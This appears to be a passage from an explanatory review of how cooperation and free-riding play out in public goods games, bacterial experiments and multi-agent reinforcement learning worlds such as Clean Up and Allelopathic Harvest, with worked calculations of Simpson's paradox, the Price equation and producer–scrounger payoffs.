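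Suppose one group of ten agents has 9 producers and another has 1. Each group plays the public goods game with r = 3 and a cost of 1. An agent leaves 1 successor plus its payoff, and successors inherit its type. Every member of the first group eats 2.7 units, so a producer leaves 2.7 successors and the free-rider leaves 3.7. In the second group, everyone eats 0.3 units.

| | Producer-rich group | Producer-poor group | Both together |
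|---|---|---|---|
| Producers before | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Successors per producer | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.46 |
| Successors per free-rider | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.54 |
| Producers after | 24.3 of 28 (86.8%) | 0.3 of 12 (2.5%) | 24.6 of 40 (61.5%) |

The producers' share falls within each group but rises overall, because the producer-rich group nearly triples in size while the other grows by a fifth. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* gives a well-known example from the early 1970s, when Berkeley's graduate school accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones. The gap arose because most women applied to the most competitive departments, and the figures for individual departments showed no bias.

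In our example, producers gain overall because of assortment. The average producer belongs to a group in which 82 per cent of members produce, counting itself, while the average free-rider belongs to one in which 18 per cent do. Each agent eats 3 units times the share of producers in its group, so the difference of 0.64 gives the average producer 1.92 more units of food than the average free-rider, which is more than the 1 unit it uses to produce.

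Producers therefore become more common in this game if r times the difference is greater than 1. If groups form at random, a producer's group differs from a free-rider's only by the producer itself, which is 1/N of the group. The condition then becomes r/N > 1, the same as for an agent deciding whether to produce. With r = 3, the difference has to exceed one third, but in random groups of ten it is only one tenth.

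### The Price equation

George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory in London, derived an equation that separates the two effects. For groups that start at the same size, it reads

w̄ Δp = Cov(w_i, p_i) + E(w_i Δp_i)

Here p_i is the initial share of producers in group i, Δp_i is the change in that share, and w_i is the factor by which the group grows. The average growth factor is w̄, and Δp is the change in the producers' share of the whole population. Cov is the covariance, the average of the product w_i p_i minus the product of the averages of w_i and p_i. It is positive if groups with a larger share of producers grow faster. E is the average over groups.

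The two groups in the example grow by factors of 2.8 and 1.2, which average 2. The covariance is

(2.8 × 0.9 + 1.2 × 0.1)/2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32

and the second term, which measures what producers lose inside their groups, is

(2.8 × (−0.0321) + 1.2 × (−0.075))/2 = −0.09

The sum is 0.23. Dividing it by the average growth factor of 2 gives 0.115, the rise from 50 to 61.5 per cent. Differences in growth between the groups added 16 percentage points, and free-riding within them subtracted 4.5.

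Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing. It can describe what happened in one generation, but predicting the next requires a model of how the groups grow. It is still useful for explaining why producers survived in a given simulation. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model of the evolution of altruism* applies it to a spatial model in which agents form colonies without any imposed grouping. Selection within colonies tended to work against altruists, so they could last only if selection among colonies made up for it.

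### Why the gain fades

If the two groups stay separate and keep growing by the same rules, the producers' gain does not last.

| Generation | Producers in the producer-rich group | Producers in the other group | Producers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 2.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 0.2% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 77.2% | under 0.1% | 72.7% |
| 4 | 70.2% | under 0.1% | 68.6% |
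| 5 | 61.6% | under 0.1% | 60.9% |
| 6 | 50.9% | under 0.1% | 50.7% |
| 7 | 38.6% | under 0.1% | 38.5% |

The producers' share of the whole population rises while the producer-rich group is taking over. By the third generation this group makes up 94 per cent of all agents, so its faster growth can add little more to that share. Free-riders continue to increase as a share of the group, and by the seventh generation producers are rarer in the population than they were at the start.

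Becker, Wienand and colleagues (2018), in *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity*, found a similar rise and fall in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*. Producers release a molecule that collects iron, which all nearby cells can use. When iron was plentiful, producers grew 3 to 10 per cent more slowly than non-producers, depending on the conditions. The researchers started groups with random proportions of the two strains, let them grow separately, and pooled samples at intervals to measure the overall share of producers.

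In this system the gain also fades because the molecule accumulates, and above a concentration of about 1 micromolar, more of it does not speed up growth. Groups with few producers reach that level later, but then grow as fast as the others. The same could happen with food in a simulation that limits how much each agent can eat. Once a group with few producers had enough food for everyone, a group with many producers would no longer outgrow it.

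### Re-forming the groups

Mixing the whole population and dividing it into new groups can restore the producers' advantage if the new groups differ enough in their share of producers. If every new group had exactly 61.5 per cent producers, the covariance would be zero and only the loss within groups would remain. Groups with very few founders differ more. If half the population are producers and each group starts with two agents drawn at random, a group has a one in four chance of starting with only producers and a one in four chance of starting with none.

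In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) tested this with two engineered strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. Producers made a molecule that switched on resistance to an antibiotic in all the cells around them. Non-producers grew faster than producers within each mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. In 19 trials, the researchers pooled ten mixtures that initially contained between about 10 and 95 per cent producers. The overall share of producers rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

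They then let the groups differ by chance. They diluted a population with 10 per cent producers so heavily that an average of two to three cells founded each of 288 groups. The groups grew without the antibiotic, then with it for 12 hours, before the researchers pooled them and repeated the process. After five rounds, producers made up over 95 per cent of the population.

The effect depended on timing as well as group size. It disappeared if the cultures grew until they could grow no further, because those that started with 20 and 80 per cent producers then reached similar sizes. The experimenters also diluted and pooled the cultures themselves, and bacteria elsewhere may not go through such a cycle. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* cites a study of small colonies of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, that found no evidence of Simpson's paradox.

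### When free-riders cause a crash

Free-riders can sometimes bring about the dilution themselves, by causing a food shortage that leaves most groups nearly empty. Cavaliere and Poyatos (2013), in *Plasticity facilitates sustainable growth in the commons*, simulated a population with room for 300 agents, all of them producers at the start. Each step of the simulation has five stages:

1. The program assigns the agents at random to groups with ten places each. Some places stay empty if the population is below 300.
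2. Each group plays the public goods game once, sharing the proceeds among the agents actually present, and then dissolves.
3. Agents that can switch between producing and idling choose what to do next.
4. Each agent duplicates with a probability equal to its payoff divided by the highest possible payoff, as long as there are empty places.
5. Each agent dies with probability 0.2.

Each new agent has a 5 in a million chance of being a cheater, a free-rider that can never produce. When the population is full, about 60 agents die and are replaced at each step, so a new cheater appears roughly every 3,300 steps.

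Cavaliere and Poyatos began with producers that never switch. With r = 4, a producer in an all-producer group has a net payoff of 3. The highest possible payoff is 3.6, which goes to a free-rider among nine producers, so the producer duplicates with probability 3/3.6, or 0.83. A free-rider that joins nine producers is certain to duplicate if there is room, while the producers do so with probability 0.72. Free-riders therefore spread, and food becomes scarce. In a full group with only one producer, a free-rider duplicates with probability 0.11, which is below the death rate, and the producer's payoff is negative, so the population crashes.

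As the population falls, the random groups shrink to a few agents each, and many consist entirely of producers or entirely of cheaters. Cheaters in all-cheater groups have no food and leave no offspring. Producers in all-producer groups still net 3 each, however few they are, and duplicate with probability 0.83. If enough of them survive, they refill the population, until another cheater appears and the cycle starts again.

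The r/N rule roughly predicts when recovery can begin if N is the number of agents actually sharing the food. Producers as a whole do better than cheaters once r divided by this number, averaged over the groups that agents find themselves in, is greater than 1. With ten places per group and r = 4, this happens when the population falls to about 120. With the same groups and r = 6.5, it happens at about 195, so producers can recover well before the population is in danger. With 60 places per group and r = 4, it happens only at about 20.

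At such low numbers, a few unlucky deaths can cause extinction. Cavaliere and Poyatos therefore recorded how often the population fell below 30 agents, using 1,000 runs of 600,000 steps for each setting. These declines and extinctions were less common at higher r and more common with larger groups, as the rough calculation suggests.

The all-producer groups in this model last because none of their members can stop producing. Independent learners in a full group of ten with r = 4 would still drift towards idleness, because selection between groups favours producers only by giving successful groups more descendants.

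### Producers that sometimes stop

Cavaliere and Poyatos next gave each agent a fixed probability of idling in any step. With r = 4 and ten places per group, extinctions were rarest when agents idled 55 per cent of the time. Idling reduced the food supply, which kept the cheaters' probability of duplicating generally below about 50 per cent even in a dense population. With more idling, severe declines were fewer but lasted longer, because all-producer groups took longer to appear. This strategy worked under a wider range of conditions than constant production, but it also failed if r was too low or groups were too large.

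Agents did better if they could respond to how many members of their last group had produced. With small groups and a low r, the most successful rule was to produce only if most of the others had. In one version, with r = 2, an agent kept producing if everyone in its last group had produced, and otherwise stopped with probability 0.7. When a cheater arrived, production therefore stopped quickly and the population crashed. Agents that were then in all-producer groups kept producing, the cheaters disappeared, and the population recovered fully.

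Barbosa and colleagues' learners, described earlier, also cut production when others stopped, but their free-rider stayed in the group and kept profiting. Here, agents that get no food leave no offspring, so the shutdown removes free-riders and can remove all the other agents too. When group size is large, groups made up entirely of producers appear only once the population is very small, so the rule often leads to extinction.

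With large groups and a high r, the opposite rule, producing only when hardly anyone else does, worked best. In one version, an agent idled with probability 0.7 if at least a tenth of its last group had produced, and always produced otherwise. Under this rule, so many agents are idle at any time that a free-rider has little advantage over them, but the population stays small even without free-riders. Low output in such a population is therefore not evidence that free-riders have invaded.

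Cavaliere and Poyatos compared types of strategy using the version of each that had the fewest extinctions. In each simulation, all the agents began with the same rule, and the only mutants were permanent free-riders. The results show which rules keep a population alive if everyone follows them, but they do not show that these rules would evolve or would win against one another.

Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, also allowed population size to change. They found that high mortality can help cooperation invade, but that cooperators still need to meet one another more often than they would by chance. A crash is not enough unless the survivors end up in groups that differ in composition.

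In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) tested the crash and recovery with bacteria. They engineered *E. coli* producers to make a shared molecule that helped cells survive a lethal antibiotic. A population with 20 per cent producers collapsed under a strong dose. The researchers then spread cells at the resulting density and composition over 96 small wells. On a representative plate, 42 wells were empty, 45 had only non-producers, 5 had both types and 4 had only producers. They expected only the four all-producer wells to recover in the second round.

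This experiment improves on the one by Chuang and colleagues because the antibiotic, rather than the experimenters, reduced the population to a few cells per well. But the researchers still divided the cells into groups by hand, and they followed only one crash and one recovery. They estimated the size of the recovery mainly from the mix of wells and the growth they measured in separate all-producer and all-non-producer cultures. Mutations could also make non-producers resistant to the antibiotic, so they survived without help from producers, though this was less common at the strong dose.

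### Feeding offspring

Producers can also end up among other producers because relatives stay close together. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by its relatedness to the helper, is greater than the helper's loss. Biologists call this kin selection. According to Gardner, kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing the same covariance in the Price equation.

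Hamilton's rule also applies to the five-agent public goods game with r = 3, where a producer loses a net 0.4 and the other four agents gain 2.4 in total. If all four are equally related to the producer, selection favours producing when their relatedness exceeds one sixth.

Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, looked for kin selection in a population of up to 2,500 agents on a grid where plants grow back on their own. A neural network controlled each agent and did not change during its life. Offspring inherited the network with small random changes. There was no reward or fitness score. Agents died when they ran out of energy, and those with at least 85 units of energy could use 30 to reproduce. An agent could also give 20 units, the amount in one plant, to an agent directly in front of it. Feeding its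 offspring this way did not help it survive.

The researchers made life harder for infants by reducing the energy infants got from food, the chance that an attempt to eat succeeded, or the chance that an attempt to move did. They ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps for each setting. Agents fed others more in worlds where fed infants outlived unfed ones by a wider margin, and they directed more of the feeding to their own offspring than chance encounters would explain. The estimated survival benefit of being fed accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in the amount of feeding, measured on a logarithmic scale, and about 12 per cent of the variation in how selective it was.

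The estimate of the benefit may include differences in lifespan that the food did not cause, because infants that live longer have more chances to be fed. Two further tests provide better evidence. The link between benefit and feeding weakened when agents could no longer recognise their own offspring. It weakened considerably more when newborns appeared at random places instead of next to their parents. Living near relatives thus seems to have mattered more than recognising them, although random placement also put most offspring out of their parents' reach.

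In the study, agents evolved to give food to their offspring without any reward for doing so. The study did not test food production, because the plants grew whether or not anyone helped, and the giver lost each meal it gave away. Copying successful policies might create similar neighbours in a farming world, but only if the copies start near their parents and share food mainly with them.

### Rewards that count relatives

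*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) builds relatedness into the reward. Each agent has a string of artificial genes, and its similarity h to another agent is the fraction of positions at which their strings match. In each interaction, an agent receives its own payoff plus h times its partner's. The agents are independent Q-learners that play the prisoner's dilemma and consider only the immediate reward.

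One experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants per gene. Each agent could tell its opponents apart but could not see their genes, and it learned separately how to treat each one. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents when the fraction of genes they shared was greater than the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. If the benefit is twice the cost, for example, the opponent must share at least four of the six genes. Without the added reward, every agent defected.

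In the other experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so they had to treat them all the same. There were eight communities of eight genetically identical agents, and agents had nine connections on average. Cooperation was more common when more connections were within the community, and when the benefit was large relative to the cost. The added reward increased cooperation, although some agents cooperated without it.

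The agreement with Hamilton's rule is not very surprising, because the rule is already part of the reward. Cooperating changes an agent's reward by h times the benefit minus the cost, so the learners only had to find out which action gave more reward. The measure of similarity also differs from relatedness in biology. Gardner describes relatedness as a statistical regression, which in effect measures how much more alike two individuals are than chance would make them. Two agents drawn at random from the 64 share half their genes on average, so the reward makes an agent value a stranger's payoff at half its own, even though their biological relatedness would be about zero.

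Rosseau and colleagues showed that simple learners cooperate when their reward includes enough of their partners' payoffs. They propose moving to Neural MMO, a video-game-like world in which agents would gather food and water, fight, reproduce and pass on mutated genes. They expect cooperation there to vary with relatedness and food supply, and strategies to become steadily more complex. They have not yet run these experiments.

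## Agents that must clean a river or replant berries

In the public goods game, all members receive a share of the food, wherever they are and whatever they did. In Clean Up, the river-and-orchard game described earlier, an agent eats only the apples it walks over, so it can't eat while it is cleaning the river. Clean Up dates from 2018, and most of the research described below appeared between 2020 and 2022. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a seven-player version. It is part of a collection of over 50 simulated worlds, with more than 250 test scenarios that place trained agents among unfamiliar ones.

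### The river and the orchard

Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as pollution rises, and above a certain level they stop growing. A player can remove a little pollution at a time, but only from the water just in front of it. Each apple is worth 1 point, and cleaning has no direct effect on a player's score.

Apples grow fastest when two players clean at once, according to Agapiou and colleagues. Suppose that the group always keeps two players at the river, that 100 apples grow as a result, and that the five players in the orchard at any moment pick equal amounts. Some players may never clean, in which case the others take longer turns to cover for them. If walking takes no time, the apples are divided like this:

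| Players who take turns cleaning | Apples for each of them | Apples for each free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.3 | – |
| 6 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |

A mixed group can thus produce as much food as an all-producer group. With five free-riders there are still 100 apples, although the two cleaners never eat any. But a player gains by no longer cleaning whenever the others clean enough without it, and each player that stops leaves the remaining cleaners with less to eat. When only two cleaners are left, either would eat more by moving to the orchard, as long as one cleaner is enough to keep a few apples growing.

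Reinforcement learners also have difficulty learning to clean. An untrained agent acts at random, so it sometimes cleans and sometimes walks over an apple. The apple brings a reward at once, which teaches the agent to go to the orchard. Cleaning brings a reward only if the agent later walks back and finds apples that the others have left. Agapiou and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99, so an apple collected 200 time steps later counts for about 13 per cent of its value.

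As agents learn to stay in the orchard, pollution can rise until no apples grow. An agent then loses nothing by cleaning, but agents that have stopped cleaning must rediscover it by chance. They have to remove enough pollution for apples to grow again, and then reach the orchard in time to eat some. Production can therefore stay at zero even if cleaning would get them apples, because they never learn that it does.

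Agapiou and colleagues trained several kinds of agent for a billion steps each, in three separate runs. Some agents learned from their own reward alone. Others, which they call prosocial, shared their rewards and so learned from the group's average. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than players that acted at random.

The self-interested agents may have failed because they had an incentive to free-ride, or because the reward for cleaning was delayed. Sharing rewards removes the incentive but also shortens the delay, since a cleaner is rewarded as soon as any agent eats an apple. Training a self-interested agent alone in the same world would help separate the two explanations. If it also failed to clean, the delay would be enough to explain the failure.

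### Trained agents among fixed cleaners and free-riders

The Melting Pot scenarios test mixed groups directly. Researchers first train a population of agents together. They then put some of these agents in a group with players whose behaviour the designers have fixed, and measure the average reward of the trained agents without any further learning. Clean Up has nine scenarios, including these six:

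| Trained agents | Fixed players | What the fixed players do | A good strategy for the trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the others do | Eat and never clean |
| 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | All clean at once, then return before the free-riders have eaten everything |
| 3 | 4 | Clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 steps, and repeat | Clean while the fixed players eat |
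| 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least two others do | Have at least two agents spend some time cleaning |
| 5 | 2 | Clean when at least three others do | Have at least three agents spend some time cleaning |
| 2 | 5 | Clean when at least three others do | Get the fixed players to start, then only eat |

The scenario with three fixed free-riders comes closest to testing whether free-riders destroy production. In our example, the four trained agents would get 10 apples each if they took turns cleaning the river, and none if nobody cleaned it. Agapiou and colleagues trained self-interested agents directly in this scenario for a billion steps to estimate the best achievable score, but these agents did no better than random players.

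This result fits free-riding, since each of the four may have left the cleaning to the other three. But self-interested agents trained only with one another also failed to beat random players in Clean Up, so the three fixed free-riders can't be the whole explanation. A better control would replace the free-riders with players that stand still and eat nothing. If the four agents then learned to clean, we could conclude that losing apples to free-riders had stopped them.

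In the scenario with four fixed cleaners, an agent that had learned to live off others should do very well, because it only has to pick apples. Yet the self-interested agents did no better than random in Clean Up as a whole. They may have done well with the cleaners and badly in other scenarios, or food may have been so scarce during training that they never learned to gather it efficiently. In the second case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term "non-production" would describe these groups better than "free-riding".

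A high score in these tests does not show that an agent helps produce food, either. With four fixed cleaners, trained agents score best by never cleaning. Scores are also scaled within each scenario, from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. A score near 1 may therefore mean very little where even specially trained agents do no better than random, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that scores in such scenarios look artificially high.

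The way the tests choose agents could also make production fail without any change in the agents' behaviour. In training, each agent controls at most one player, but in the tests the program draws an agent afresh for each place, so the same agent may fill several. Suppose two of seven trained agents have specialised in cleaning and the other five only eat. A random draw of four will contain no cleaner about 26 per cent of the time. Such a group would produce nothing, even though the original seven produced plenty and no agent had stopped working in response to the free-riders.

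In the scenario with five conditional cleaners, a mixed group can keep producing even though the two visitors only eat. Each cleaner requires at least three others to be cleaning, and once all five have started, it sees four. The producers that Barbosa and colleagues trained were less tolerant and often stopped when only three of the five had produced. Tolerating free-riders keeps the food supply going, but it also removes their reason to help.

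### Replanting berries

Allelopathic Harvest is a world in which agents improve the food supply by changing what grows. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) trained 24 independent learners in a field of 685 berry plants. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so the field is most productive when every plant is the same colour. An agent can change the colour of an unripe plant, but doing so takes time it could have spent eating.

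Eating a berry makes the plant unripe again without destroying it, so agents can't ruin the field by over-harvesting. This makes the world better suited to studying production than one in which plants can die out, because if the field stays unproductive, the agents have planted too little or planted conflicting colours.

Agents come into conflict because they have different tastes. Every berry is worth at least 1 point, but each agent usually has a favourite colour worth 2. Agents that prefer red and agents that prefer green would both do better with a field of one colour, but they disagree about which colour.

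Köster and colleagues distinguish two obstacles. The start-up problem occurs early, when few agents are contributing and any effort may be wasted, for instance because the others plant a different colour. The free-rider problem occurs later, when the field is already fairly productive and each agent would rather eat while others finish the planting.

The difference is simple to calculate for the Melting Pot version of the game, which has 16 players and 348 plants in three colours. In each step, an unripe plant ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that players eat berries as soon as they ripen, share them equally and have no favourite colour, and that the two less common colours have equal numbers of plants, or as close to equal as possible.

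| Plants of the leading colour | Berries per 100 steps, all players | Extra berries per 100 steps from one more replanting, all players | The planter's share of the extra | One player's harvest in a single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 20 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 174 | 23 | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| 232 | 30 | 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| 290 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| 347 | 60 | 0.35 | 0.022 | 0.038 |

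At a discount factor of 0.99, a steady stream of food is worth as much as 100 undiscounted steps of it, so the table can be read as a comparison of gains and losses. The first agent to replant adds 0.001 berries for the whole group and loses 0.013 if the work takes one step. The start-up problem is that even an agent that cared about everyone equally would have no reason to start unless others were likely to follow. When only one plant remains, replanting it adds 0.35 berries for the group, but the planter gets 0.022 of them and loses 0.038. The work is now worthwhile for the group but not for the agent that does it, which is the free-rider problem.

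The planter's loss also depends on discounting. An agent that did not discount the future, and had all 2,000 steps of an episode ahead of it, would get about 0.43 berries from replanting the last plant, more than ten times what it could harvest in a single step. Free-riding in this world can therefore result from sharing and discounting together when neither would be enough alone.

### One colour or five

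To separate the two problems, Köster and colleagues varied the colours at the start of each episode and the agents' tastes.

| Colours at the start | Tastes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One | All agents prefer that colour | Highest reward |
| One | Four equal groups with different favourites | Agents ate as many berries as possible, without planting or fighting |
| Five | All agents prefer the same colour | Fewer berries, because agents stopped planting too early |
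| Five | Four equal groups with different favourites | Fewest berries, and more fighting |

When the field started with a single colour, it stayed that way even if most agents preferred another. An agent that replants a few plants gains very little, because berries of a rare colour hardly ever ripen. In the Melting Pot version, if agents turned 10 of 348 green plants red, the group would lose 3.4 green berries per 100 steps and gain only 0.05 red ones.

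The food supply in the single-colour groups lasts without any production because plants keep their colour when left alone, whereas a river gets dirty again when agents stop cleaning it. These groups therefore show that agents can learn not to damage a good field, but they don't show that producers will keep producing.

The agents all preferred the same one of five colours, but they failed to make the field a single colour. On average, the leading colour made up about 58 per cent of the plants. Köster and colleagues attribute this to free-riding, because once the leading colour reached this level, agents preferred to harvest and leave further planting to others.

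Part of the gap between the one-colour and five-colour groups is unavoidable, since a field that starts with five colours takes time to replant. But this should be quick, because with 137 plants of each colour, the 24 agents need to change 548 plants, or about 23 each, in an episode of 8,000 steps. Free-riding is therefore a plausible explanation for most of the gap. Training the same agents on the group's total reward would test this. If the group still stopped at around 58 per cent, the cause would be something other than free-riding, such as difficulty in learning.

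The two five-colour settings show the start-up problem: agents with different favourites replanted less, fought more and ate less than agents that shared a favourite. Köster and colleagues also varied the size of the largest group. Agents contributed very little towards any common colour when that group was below a certain size. Above that size, some populations became much more productive, but others of the same kind did not.

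Agreement sometimes emerged slowly. In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, while three smaller groups of five, four and four preferred other colours. Each group first planted its own favourite. Over time, one smaller group and then another switched to planting red, and the agents spent less time overwriting one another's work. Each agent had learned what brought it more reward, without planning with the others.

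The Melting Pot scenarios for Allelopathic Harvest test agreement on a colour more than free-riding. In all three, the designers selected the fixed players for their tendency to plant red or green. In one, four agents that prefer red join twelve that plant green, and the four do best by accepting green.

### Punishing free-riders

Agents in both worlds can fire a beam that temporarily disables another player. They can use it to punish free-riders or to remove a rival who is about to take a berry. In Köster and colleagues' experiments, agents came closer to a single colour when the researchers turned off the beam. The ability to punish did not help on its own, probably because agents often used the beam for other purposes.

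Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tried to make punishment more consistent. Their agents all saw a record of who had fired at whom and who had held back when they could have fired. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicted from an image whether the group would punish the player in view. An agent that punished received a bonus if its classifier had predicted punishment and a penalty, usually twice as large, if it had not, while an agent that held back received neither.

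The researchers tested these agents in a 16-player version of Allelopathic Harvest and in a modified Clean Up with two types of pollution. In this Clean Up, apples grow only if agents remove more of one type than the other, so agents face a start-up problem in which they have to agree on which type to clean. In both worlds, players take on the colour of their latest work, and eating can turn them grey. The first hit freezes a player for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps takes away 10 points and removes the player for 25 steps.

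Vinitsky and colleagues compared agents that had the classifier and bonus with ordinary learners, in 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of the modified Clean Up. The new agents earned more in both worlds. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour grew to more than 50 per cent of the plants on average. These earnings included points lost through punishment but not the bonus for punishing, so the improvement came from the food supply.

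The agents changed whom they punished. An agent that worked towards the group's chosen colour was now less likely to be punished than one that free-rode or planted another colour. The number of hits rose in Clean Up but stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest.

The method amplified whatever pattern of punishment arose early in training, good or bad. Some groups settled on blue berries, although half the agents preferred red and the other half preferred green. Even that could be better than having no common colour, but every agent got less than it would have from a field of either red or green berries.

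In the main runs, the classifier stopped learning after 50 million steps. When the researchers let it continue learning in the modified Clean Up, the group's reward rose sharply at first and then fell, possibly because agents no longer saw the behaviour they had suppressed, so their classifiers stopped predicting punishment for it. In the same environment, agents that learned only from punishments they witnessed themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as those with the shared record.

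Colour also makes free-riders unusually easy to identify, although a producer that stops to eat may turn grey and look like an agent that never works. Without a visible mark, an agent would have to remember what others had done, and Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier processed only one image at a time.

### Who pays for punishment

Punishing takes time, because an agent can't move in the step when it fires and has to wait before firing again. If its target then starts cleaning, everyone in the orchard benefits, including agents that never punish anyone. Punishment is therefore a public good too, and leaving it to others is known as second-order free-riding.

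In the five-agent public goods game with r = 3, if an agent punishes a free-rider and thereby gets it to produce for one round, each member receives an extra 0.6 units of food. The punisher gains if it gives up less than 0.6 units to punish, but it would gain more if another member did the punishing. If punishing means giving up more than 0.6 units, no member gains by doing it, although the group may.

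Vinitsky and colleagues rewarded their agents for punishing with a bonus that did not come out of the other agents' food. Their results show that well-directed punishment can support production, but not whether agents would take on the work of punishing if food were their only reward.

Phasing out the bonus after agents have learned to produce could test this. If punishment stopped first and production declined afterwards, second-order free-riding would be a likely cause. Removing the beam instead would show whether the food agents received was enough to keep them working without the threat of punishment.

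### Paying the cleaners

Another solution is for those who benefit from cleaning to feed those who do it. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues studied this in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022), using two simpler games on a 10-by-10 grid, where each of 100 agents interacts with its eight neighbours. In the first game, each agent chooses at every step to be a forager, hunter, cleaner or soldier. Foragers and hunters get food. Cleaners stop waste from building up around them, and soldiers protect their neighbours from attacks that take all their food, but cleaners and soldiers get no food from their roles.

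Agents learned which role brought them the most reward, but occasionally chose at random. After each step, they transferred food according to a table of rules that applied to everyone. A rule might require every hunter to give a certain amount to each neighbouring cleaner, or to take a certain amount from each neighbouring forager. Transfers moved food from one agent to another without destroying anything, unlike the beam in Clean Up.

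A separate program, rather than the agents, chose these rules. It began with random amounts and repeatedly changed, added or removed a rule. It kept the new table if agents that learned under it had a higher average payoff, after a small deduction for each rule. Yaman and colleagues ran this process 30 times for each of five settings, which differed in the amount of waste and the number of attacks.

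In a setting with waste but no attacks, one of the resulting tables had just two rules:

1. Hunters take 1.45 units from each neighbouring forager.
2. Hunters give 0.60 units to each neighbouring cleaner.

The first rule encourages foragers to become hunters. Hunting yields more than foraging, up to 6 units per step, but only if enough neighbours hunt too. The second rule supports the cleaners. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters receives 4.8 units, and each hunter keeps 5.4 if it has only one cleaner next to it. Without cleaners, waste would eventually reduce a hunter's catch from 6 units to zero.

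Cleaning, at 4.8 units, is thus much better than hunting amid waste. But hunting would yield close to 6 units until the waste built up, so a cleaner that judges roles by their immediate reward might briefly switch to hunting now and then, even under a good set of rules.

Without transfers, self-interested agents all became foragers and did worst of the groups that Yaman and colleagues compared. Agents that learned from their neighbours' rewards, either alone or averaged with their own, did better. Agents with transfers, which rewarded them for the particular jobs the group needed, did better still. They came closest to the best arrangement the researchers could find by assigning roles directly.

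The second game, a shared pasture, involves both production and restraint. Agents can graze considerately or greedily, or they can become workers, who get no food but may help the grass grow back faster. Self-interested agents grazed greedily and soon used up the grass. This was mainly a failure of restraint, although none of them chose to be a worker either.

The transfer rules were less reliable in the pasture. With the deduction for extra rules, only 4 of 30 attempts in one setting and 7 of 30 in another produced rules that kept the grass growing. Some agents also became workers in a setting where workers had no effect on growth. They helped only by not grazing, so counting workers would have been a misleading way to measure production.

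In these games, the hunters benefit from the cleaning and feed the cleaners out of their own catch, but this arrangement is also open to free-riding. A single hunter would do better by keeping its 0.60 units while its seven neighbours continued to give theirs. It would have 6 units instead of 5.4, and the cleaner would still receive 4.2. If all eight hunters did the same, the cleaner would get nothing and would have good reason to stop.

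Yaman and colleagues made the transfers compulsory, so hunters could not refuse to make them. They justify this by assuming a further norm that requires everyone to follow the rules, and they cite experiments and field studies in which people enforce norms. Their program also selected rules for their effect on the whole group, so a rule could survive even if individual hunters preferred to ignore it. If each hunter could learn whether to make the transfers, as it learns which role to take, cleaners would keep receiving them only if hunters had their own reason to continue.

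## When producers can keep or defend their output

In Yaman and colleagues' simulations, hunters fed the cleaners because the rules forced them to. Producers that can keep their own food do not need others to feed them. In the five-agent example near the start, full control over the harvest eliminated the incentive to free-ride. But a producer often controls only part of what it finds or grows. A bird that uncovers a patch of seeds, for example, may swallow a few before the rest of the flock arrives.

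### The finder's share

Biologists study this situation with the producer–scrounger game. Producers search for food, while scroungers, or free-riders, rely on what producers find. A producer first eats a fraction s of its find, called the finder's share, then splits the rest equally with all the free-riders. Producing carries no penalty except that a producer gets none of the food other producers find.

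Suppose there are ten agents, each producer finds 1 unit of food, and the finder's share is 0.4. If k agents produce, each find leaves 0.6 units for the finder and 10 − k free-riders, which makes 11 − k equal portions. The payoffs are

producer: 0.4 + 0.6/(11 − k)

free-rider: 0.6k/(11 − k)

| Producers | Each producer eats | Each free-rider eats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | – |
| 9 | 0.70 | 2.70 |
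| 7 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

The payoffs are equal when 0.4(11 − k) + 0.6 = 0.6k, which gives k = 5, so half the group produces. For n agents and any finder's share s, the same calculation gives a producing fraction of s + 1/n, up to a maximum of 1.

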